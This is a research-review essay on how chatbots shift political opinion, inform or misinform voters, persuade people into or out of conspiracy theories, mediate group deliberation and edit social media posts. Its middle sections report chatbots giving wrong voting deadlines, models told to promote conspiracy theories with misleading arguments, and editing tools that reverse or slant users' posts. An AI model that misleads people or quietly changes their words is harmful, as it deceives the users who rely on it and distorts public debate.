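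Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than citizens with opposing views would be, though they didn't test this. People without firm opinions may also have formed some during the conversation and moved away from the middle, as they probably did in Epstein and Li's search experiments. The opening message encouraged this by asking for help exploring their views.

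The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly only on emissions targets, and that difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for testing 12 topics. The experiment could have missed moderate differences, though, because an average of about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Participants rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. A chatbot's popularity may therefore be a poor guide to how it changes people's opinions.

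The experiment surveyed people right after a single conversation, so it can't show how years of chatbot use affect the spread of opinion. It also can't show whether replacing social media with chatbots would bring people's opinions closer together, because the control group didn't spend those ten minutes on social media.

### How people can move together without moving closer

It may seem odd that the participants moved in a common direction and didn't become more alike. The arithmetic is easier to follow if each person's new view is the old view plus a shift:

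**Var(new) = Var(old) + Var(shift) + 2 Cov(old, shift)**

The average shift doesn't appear in this formula. What matters for the spread is how much the shifts differ between people and whether they depend on where people started. In each row of this table, views start with an average of 5 and an SD of 2, and the average rises by 0.4 points:

| How people react | New average | New SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
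| Everyone moves up by exactly 0.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Shifts also vary at random, with an SD of 0.65 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.4 and also 5% further from the old average | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Shifts vary at random as above, and everyone also moves an eighth of the way back to the old average | 5.4 | 1.87 |

In the second row, people hear similar arguments but react differently. One voter learns that a wealth tax would raise billions and supports it more, while another with the same initial opinion hears how hard it is to value private companies and supports it less. The SD can rise by 0.1 even if nobody is an extremist and the chatbot doesn't flatter anyone.

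In the third row, the SD rises by the same amount because people move away from those they already disagreed with, as they might if a chatbot reinforced their views. In principle, the gap between the parties could distinguish these two explanations, because it would stay the same in the second row and grow by 5% in the third. But the change of 0.03 points that Hewitt and colleagues measured is too small and imprecise to favor either.

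The last row reproduces the fall of 0.13 in the deliberative polls. Reactions vary as much as in the second row, but people with views far from the average also move toward it. They could do so because they meet people who disagree, or because they want to get along with the group, a motive that a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't involve.

### Did ChatGPT polarize Reddit?

An experiment with a single conversation can't capture how public debate changes when a new technology enters it. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum.

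The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its words with speeches in Congress in 2021. Democrats used "gun violence" more often, for instance, and Republicans "gas prices." They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, with the three months after it, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove seasonal patterns. If liberals' average score fell by 0.005 in the winter of the launch and by 0.002 the winter before, the estimated effect would be −0.003.

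That was the actual estimate for liberals, and for conservatives it was about +0.003. These shifts are tiny on a scale from −1 to +1, but most comments score close to zero, so according to Wang and colleagues they were enough to move the median comment on each side into that side's most extreme 30%. Over the same period, hostile and toxic language declined slightly on both sides. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increased ideological polarization while making the discussion more civil.

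The causal claim has a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June 1 to December 1, 2021, a period that includes the three "before" months of the comparison year. Suppose someone who rarely comments used the phrase "gun violence" in October 2021. That comment would help classify the person as a liberal, but their next few comments would probably be closer to neutral. Liberals and conservatives would then both appear to become more moderate after November 2021, even if no one had changed their mind.

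In the winter of ChatGPT's launch, the months before and after the launch both came long after users were classified, so no similar drop would appear. Subtracting the previous year's false moderation would then make both sides look more extreme just after the launch. This error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because a few comments decide how they are classified. The effect was in fact about four times as large among less active liberals as among active ones, with a similar pattern among conservatives. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to less active users relying more on ChatGPT.

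The evidence that commenters relied on an LLM is also weak. The researchers used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers then labeled the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as LLM-assisted. These comments moved toward the slant of whatever they were replying to, which the researchers describe as a sign of sycophancy. But a reply that repeats a post's vocabulary would also get a slant score similar to the post's.

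Political events could also explain the result. The midterm elections took place three weeks before the launch, and tempers may have cooled afterwards. To rule out such causes, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened on earlier dates, including the date of the midterms, and found no similar polarization. Those checks can't rule out the effects of events after the launch, such as the fight over electing a Speaker of the House in January 2023.

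The researchers stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed, so even if ChatGPT did change the discussion, it may not have changed opinions. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots push opinions apart. The classification problem doesn't explain the decline in hostility as easily, because the researchers didn't classify people by hostility, but the decline could still have causes other than ChatGPT.

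### Chatbots that cross party lines

Several experiments assigned chatbots roles meant to bring opponents closer together. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue they cared about and state their position. Each then had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which posed as a supporter of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers expected the conversations to reduce polarization most when the chatbot expressed an opinion unusual for its claimed party.

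The comparison group talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. One outcome was affective polarization, measured by how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Talking to an opponent who agreed reduced it by 5.3 points, mostly by making people warmer toward the other party. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making people cooler toward their own. Both kinds of conversation also made people see the parties as less divided on the issue.

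Participants became less hostile, but their own positions didn't measurably change, so the spread of opinion stayed the same. At least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked with an ally who disagreed with them saw their party as further from their own position.

In two other experiments with 1,035 people, chatbots that argued against participants' most polarized views did make their positions on those issues less polarized (Hruschka and Appel, 2026). Chatbots that listened actively and were more receptive also did more to improve participants' feelings toward human opponents.

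In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more moderate by hearing the other side or by having to argue for it. Some of their 527 American participants defended their own view against a chatbot. Others argued for the opposing view while the chatbot took their usual side. Only 58 people were in the comparison groups, which wrote an essay for or against their own view without a chatbot.

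In conversations with the chatbot, people who defended their own view moved 0.20 SD further toward the other side than those who argued against it, and 0.43 SD further than people who defended their own view in an essay. The chatbot had no advantage over essays for people who argued against their own view, or overall. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who wrote an essay.

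Participants in these two studies probably changed their positions because the chatbot consistently argued for the opposing side. In the simple model, this arrangement narrows the spread of opinion most. Kim and colleagues' participants had chosen an issue that mattered to them, which may be why their positions barely moved.

An ordinary chatbot could play the same role, but someone would have to ask it to. Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations, so a company competing for users' attention has little reason to make such conversations the default.

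## Do chatbots leave people better informed and better at deliberating?

People's opinions may become more alike because they have learned the same facts or because they have made the same mistake. If a chatbot gave 100,000 Californians the same wrong voter registration deadline, they would all agree on the date, and some of them would miss their chance to vote.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

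The best evidence on political knowledge comes from Britain. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports a survey of 2,499 adults in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the election. When asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The "one in eight" voters cited in the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* corresponds to the 13% figure, the higher of these two estimates of chatbot use.

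The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral). They then rated the statements again.

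After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it more and false ones less, by almost the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between the two kinds of belief by 0.26. The gap widened by 0.02 more with chatbots than with search, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users could therefore have learned anywhere from about a third less than searchers to about half more. The trial rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots, but it doesn't rule out a difference larger than the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, and searchers took about 20.

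Researching these topics also moved people's opinions towards progressive positions, again by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. A leftward shift after using a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot is slanted.

In a second trial, 1,711 people used a standard GPT-4o, a version instructed to support the user's existing beliefs, or a version instructed to persuade the user of a randomly chosen side. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people learned on average. But both instructed versions argued for different sides with different users, and shifts in opposite directions would tend to cancel out in the average. The result is therefore weak evidence that such instructions are harmless.

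American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

Two other experiments tested chatbots that drew on selected sources. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a digital version of the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the same kind of information. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans that tested a chatbot using data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. Compared with people who used their preferred source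 of election information, the chatbot's users chose candidates whose policies matched their own preferences more closely and reported less hostility towards the other party.

That second result means better information could leave the spread of votes unchanged or even widen it. If voters on both sides learn which candidate agrees with them, they have more reason to vote differently from each other.

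### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many people in these trials had no firm beliefs about the subjects they looked up. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers already think they know what happened. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, which were often smaller or absent among the most committed believers.

In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with an LLM instructed to argue against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

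In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why this works by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans rated their belief in their own theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Average ratings before the conversation were about 80.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (GPT-4) | Standard | 10.9 points |
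| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second (GPT-5.2) | Standard | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

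Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. But the comparisons in the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so tone or format may also have contributed. The conversations worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI more, but they also worked on people with little trust in it.

The evidence that facts change people's minds is stronger for conspiracy beliefs than in the political persuasion experiments, where telling models to use facts made some more persuasive but made GPT-5 less persuasive. A likely reason is that conspiracy theories make factual claims. Evidence that aircraft trails are condensation bears directly on whether they are a government plot, whereas support for a wealth tax also depends on values.

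Most believers still believed their theory after the conversation. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something else. Beliefs also became more spread out, although the AI had argued against everyone's theory. In the standard version of the first experiment, the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6. The researchers had included only people in the upper half of the scale, so beliefs started close together and then fell by different amounts. Among the general public, where many people already reject these theories, the same conversations might bring beliefs closer together.

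The method also works on political subjects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in the claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong, and confidence fell most among the strongest believers. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports lasting reductions in belief, along with more favorable views of Jews.

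### Talking people into them

An LLM that can find good evidence against a conspiracy theory can also invent evidence for it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

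| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | When told to argue against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage, but very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of those participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People rated the misleading version of the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, so user satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem.

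GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds. This was partly because the model then declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it while presenting accurate information. When told to promote a theory without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

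Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the share of false claims to about 6%, yet people who heard the case for a conspiracy still came to believe it slightly more. The model could still mislead people by leaving out context, and checking each claim separately would not detect that.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to about six points below its starting level. But participants received the correction immediately, and someone misled outside the experiment might never get one.

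The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for it raised the share of supportive posts by less than nine points with Claude and Grok, and those increases were not statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. Accurate corrections might therefore spread further than conspiracy theories, although nobody in the experiment published a post.

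Together, these experiments show that a conversation with an LLM is an effective way to change factual beliefs, but not that it makes them more accurate. Whether beliefs become more accurate depends on the model's instructions, which most users never see, and on whether the model will follow them when they call for deception.

### Wrong deadlines and disguised sources

A chatbot can misinform voters even without dishonest instructions. The British trial covered widely discussed subjects, and its older models had plenty of text about them to learn from. Voting rules are harder for a chatbot to get right because they differ by state and change between elections.

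Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. The study covered 151,872 answers and found significant gaps between English and Spanish answers (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

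Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Other audits found worse results, partly because of what they counted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. Long answers can easily fail that test, since an answer with 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, has about a one in three chance of containing an error. States United's *AI and Elections* finds that accuracy is improving, but that ChatGPT and Google AI still give incomplete and inconsistent answers.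 According to States United's announcement, the two sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

Retrieval, which made chatbots' answers more diverse, can also bring in bad sources. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on subjects covered by "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts as reporting that 48.2% of the answers (about 81 of 168) cited a pink slime site. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

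NewsGuard built its questions around these sites' own coverage, so the share would be lower for ordinary questions about the election. Each chatbot's score is based on only 24 answers, so the difference between ChatGPT (71%) and Claude (50%) may be due to chance. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps because the left-leaning sites publish more.

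These audits are consistent with the trials in which chatbot users became better informed. The audits compare chatbots with a perfect answer, whereas the trials compare them with a search engine, which can also lead people to an outdated page or a fake local newspaper. People can learn more true things about immigration from a chatbot and still get the wrong voter registration deadline. That mistake can keep them from voting, while a small error about policy may hardly affect their overall judgment.

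### A machine for finding common ground

Deliberation includes being well informed, giving other people reasons and responding to theirs. The private conversations in *DeliberationBench* lacked that exchange between people, but other researchers have used LLMs as mediators between people.

The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine" from Google DeepMind, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. It works in five steps:

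1. **Write.** Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question.
2. **Draft.** An LLM writes several candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects those with the broadest predicted support.
3. **Rank.** The members rank the selected statements, and the system combines their rankings to choose a winner.
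4. **Criticize.** Each member writes what is wrong with the winning statement or missing from it.
5. **Revise.** The LLM uses the original opinions and the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members rank those.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, participants' views had moved closer together. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

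Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to examine whether common statements erased the minority's view. They found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. In a group with four supporters of Proposition 40 and one opponent, for instance, the statement might back the tax but call for a plan for when the money runs out. The opponent would have influenced the wording without changing the group's position. Such a statement preserves an argument that a simple vote would have left out, but it could also make the group look more united than it is.

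Related projects give the model different amounts of power. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) sorts them by whether the LLM summarizes opinions, combines them, represents people by predicting their preferences, or facilitates discussion. In one project called "Generative Social Choice", GPT-4 wrote new statements that it predicted people would support. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The participants never discussed abortion with each other, so this is evidence that the model could describe their opinions, but not that they deliberated.

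Lazar and Manuali think the record of such projects is mixed. They argue that people shouldn't automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, even if a model would do them well. They also want to keep LLMs out of formal decisions, where competing interests call for a fair and transparent procedure. They are more hopeful about LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. A statement from the Habermas Machine would fit this view better as a contribution to public debate than as a substitute for a vote on Proposition 40.

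### Why private conversations are different

A mediated group can narrow the spread of opinion almost as much as a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. Suppose voters' views of Proposition 40 have a standard deviation of 2. The voters form random groups of five, each group's statement reflects its members' average view, and each voter gives that statement a weight of 0.2. In the simple model, the standard deviation falls to about 1.69, compared with 1.6 if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer.

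The main difference is that a uniform answer moves everyone towards the position the model's training and instructions produced, while mediation moves each group towards its own members' views. Different groups can therefore reach different conclusions, and mediation has no built-in tendency to shift average opinion. A slanted mediator could still bias the statements, but members could object before settling on one.

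Mediation also changes which reasons people encounter. A chatbot can give a supporter of Proposition 40 the case against it, but it has to predict which objections matter. In a group, the objection comes from somebody who holds it, perhaps an accountant who has tried to value a private company and knows how much valuations can vary. The accountant might make the same point in a private conversation with a chatbot, but the chatbot wouldn't pass it on to anyone else.

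In the Habermas Machine, group members read one another's reasons mostly in the model's wording. This may remove insults and help people who write badly, but it also removes signs of how strongly someone feels. The system is designed to find statements that members will endorse, and it doesn't check whether those statements are true. A group that starts with a wrong estimate of a tax's revenue could end up with a clear, fair and widely supported statement that repeats the error.

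## How could small shifts add up across a society?

Unlike members of a mediated group, who know that a model is rewriting their views, readers on social media usually can't tell when an AI tool has polished a post about Proposition 40. If the tool makes every post slightly more favorable to the tax, readers will slightly overestimate other people's support for it. Some will adjust their own views and write their next posts accordingly. Whether these small shifts fade or accumulate is a question for opinion dynamics, the mathematical modeling of how people influence one another's views.

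### Edits that change the message

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn arguments into social media posts and improve posts that people had written. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing its embedding with those of human-written texts on each side. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, because users would be unlikely to publish them.

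Even so, the models shifted the stance on most topics, mostly in the same direction across companies. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favorable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favorable to atheism, so its shifts weren't simply to the left. Part of the shift may come from a preference for upbeat writing, since some prompts asked for more engaging or polished posts. In one feminist post, the author wrote that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". A Llama model changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

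Reversals were common too. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as favorable to it, but reversed only 0.4% of the feminist posts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. A Llama model replaced the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" with "#ProChoice". Classifiers based on embeddings could score a cheerful tone as support, so the true rates may be lower. But when the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative views, its bias in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed, which suggests the scores reflect more than tone.

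A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). For example, the models wrote favorable statements about atheism, but their edits shifted posts against it. An audit of default answers would therefore miss some of the bias. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

### How a network passes opinions on

In the simplest models of opinion dynamics, people keep averaging their neighbors' opinions until everyone agrees, which rarely happens in large societies. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model, everyone has a permanent attachment to their original view, so disagreement lasts. *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that the opinions people express in this model still end up closer together than their original ones. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and a colleague have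 described the Friedkin-Johnsen model as the only such model tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

In each round, everyone updates their opinion like this:

**next opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × neighbors' average opinion**

A person's innate opinion is what they thought before the discussion began, and it never changes. Stubbornness, λ, is the weight they give that opinion. At 1 they would ignore everybody else, and at 0 they would adopt the average opinion of their neighbors, the people whose opinions they see, with more influential neighbors counting more.

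Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI between neighbors, so that people respond to an edited version of each opinion:

**perceived opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν**

Here ν is the neutral point, the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged. It need not be politically neutral. The AI pulls every other opinion towards ν with a strength of 1 − *m*. If *m* is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a post expressing an opinion of 0.5 appears to express 0.54. The effect on the network is like giving everyone an extra neighbor who always holds the opinion ν.

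Suppose the average opinion of Proposition 40 is 0.5 and λ is 0.3. The AI's one-off bias, before people influence each other, is 0.04. After one round, the average rises to only 0.528, because people partly keep their innate opinions. But the next posts start from 0.528, and the AI pulls those towards 0.7 as well. The average reaches 0.544 after the second round and 0.552 after the third, and settles at about 0.564. The lasting shift is 0.064, 1.6 times the one-off bias.

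The general formula is:

**amplification = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))**

With these numbers it gives 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. If *m* is 0.8, the network enlarges the bias only when λ is below about 0.44. In a more stubborn population, the result falls below 1 and the network shrinks the bias. The AI also can't pull the average past its own neutral point. In the example, the average moves about a third of the way there.

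The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the same AI edits every post, and that its pull follows the straight-line rule above. It also assumes that each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, which rules out celebrities and news outlets. In the model, innate opinions never change, so the average would drift back to 0.5 if the platform removed the tool.

### The gap between two communities

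The paper concentrates on average opinion, but its equations also imply a change in the spread. Imagine two equally large communities, one skeptical of the tax and one supportive, whose members give 95% of their attention to their own side and 5% to the other. Influence is symmetric, meaning that any two people affect each other equally. One round of averaging then leaves 0.95 − 0.05, or 90%, of the gap between the communities. This figure is an eigenvalue of the network, written μ. Once opinions settle, the share of the innate gap that remains is:

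**remaining gap = λ / (1 − (1 − λ) × m × μ)**

Without AI, *m* is 1 and the communities keep 0.3 / 0.37, or 81%, of their innate gap. With the AI from the example, they keep 0.3 / 0.496, or 60%. As in the simple model, the slant doesn't affect how much the gap narrows, because the neutral point isn't in the formula.

If the communities' innate opinions average 0.3 and 0.7, ordinary discussion brings them to 0.34 and 0.66. With the AI, they settle at 0.44 and 0.68. The AI shifts the skeptics by about 0.1 and the supporters by only 0.02, because its neutral point is where the supporters started.

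This narrowing depends on *m* being below 1, meaning that edits bring posts from both sides closer together. An AI that made supporters' posts more enthusiastic and skeptics' posts angrier would have the opposite effect. Some edits made a post more emphatic in the direction it already leaned, so the calculation shows what a uniform pull would do and does not predict the effect of any real tool.

### Simulations on real networks

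Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight-line rule with a curve for each topic, estimated from Gemma's actual edits. They then simulated discussions on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. A fixed share of users always had their posts edited, and the rest never did.

The simulated public leaned against abortion at first and became more favorable to it as more people used the AI. When the AI edited the posts of 60% of users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

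The 8.9 figure is the highest from a range of settings. A ratio can also be high because its denominator is small, for instance if the AI pulls supporters down nearly as much as it pulls opponents up. The researchers used real connections between users but assigned their opinions at random, whereas real supporters of a cause tend to follow each other.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

An AI can also mediate how people read each other's posts. X's "Explain this post" button has Grok add context to what someone else wrote. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016. They ran Grok five times per post, producing three claims each time, and GPT-5.4 classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

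Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. Most claims about pro-life posts supported the post's position, and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Only one clearly increased the bias, the guideline telling Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended the effect. The audit covers one topic and a small set of old posts, but it is good evidence that a company can change the slant of the context every reader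 sees by editing a sentence.

### When models learn from their own influence

The AI in these network models never changes, but developers train new AI systems on text that people wrote partly with the help of older ones. If the older systems gave a narrow set of answers, the new ones could give an even narrower set.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who can pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge, or less to learn from an AI that covers only the middle of it. What they learn feeds into a shared stock of public knowledge. In the model, when the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount.

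That number depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. The default version omitted more than 40% of the range, while a version that omitted only the rarest ideas did little harm. So the rising diversity of chatbots' answers since 2022 is reassuring. People in the model could also limit the damage if they quickly noticed that neglected knowledge had become more valuable. The losses kept growing only when each new generation mistook the narrowed range for everything there was to know.

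Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route to a similar result. When people work something out for themselves, they benefit personally and add a little to what everyone knows. If AI does the work, that shared contribution is lost. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people will make, which Acemoglu and his colleagues didn't measure. It also calls their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend.

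Retrieval could feed a model's earlier answers into its later ones without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that models' answers become less varied when they retrieve documents they wrote themselves. It adds that a person who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies and then writes an article about them also passes on the model's answer. A program that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a human wrote it. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

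### Could a false belief become permanent?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback between people and AI could lock a society into a false belief. In their model, each person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the revenue from Proposition 40, and keeps receiving noisy evidence about it. An AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined estimate. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the AI. They become more confident, the AI learns from their more confident beliefs, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

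The outcome depends on three numbers:

**number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI**

Trust here is how much of another party's claimed certainty someone accepts, as a fraction. If the product of the number of users and the trust in each direction is below 1, the echoes die away and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, trust of 0.09 in both directions gives 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and trust of 0.11 gives 1.21.

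Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so this threshold may be less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with a billion users. The result also holds only if people never realize that they are hearing their own beliefs back. And lock-in here means only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value, so an estimate of $69 billion would count as locked in if the truth were $70 billion.

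The researchers then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" played by the same model. The only information the authority received was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, it started evenly balanced around 0.5 and finished around 0.9. Averaging alone would have kept it near the middle, so the move to an extreme probably reflects how this model revises opinions when told to trust an authority, and real people may respond differently.

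Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat to measure how varied the concepts in users' own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downwards after each of three updates to the underlying models. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis also linked updates to lower variety, but only two of the links were statistically significant.

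The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might use an updated model for different tasks, and what they write to a chatbot isn't necessarily what they believe.

### Networks of people and models

Only an experiment with real people can show how they respond to a mixture of human and AI voices. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each one a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants saw the statements from neighboring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. A new participant then took over the position, and this continued for eight rounds.

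The researchers scored each statement as −1 (no), 0 (neutral or mixed) or 1 (yes) and measured the variance of the scores. The final variance was 0.45 in a network of people, an average of 0.36 in networks of Grok models, and 0.20 in a network with equal numbers of people and Grok models. In that last network, statements denying the risk disappeared.

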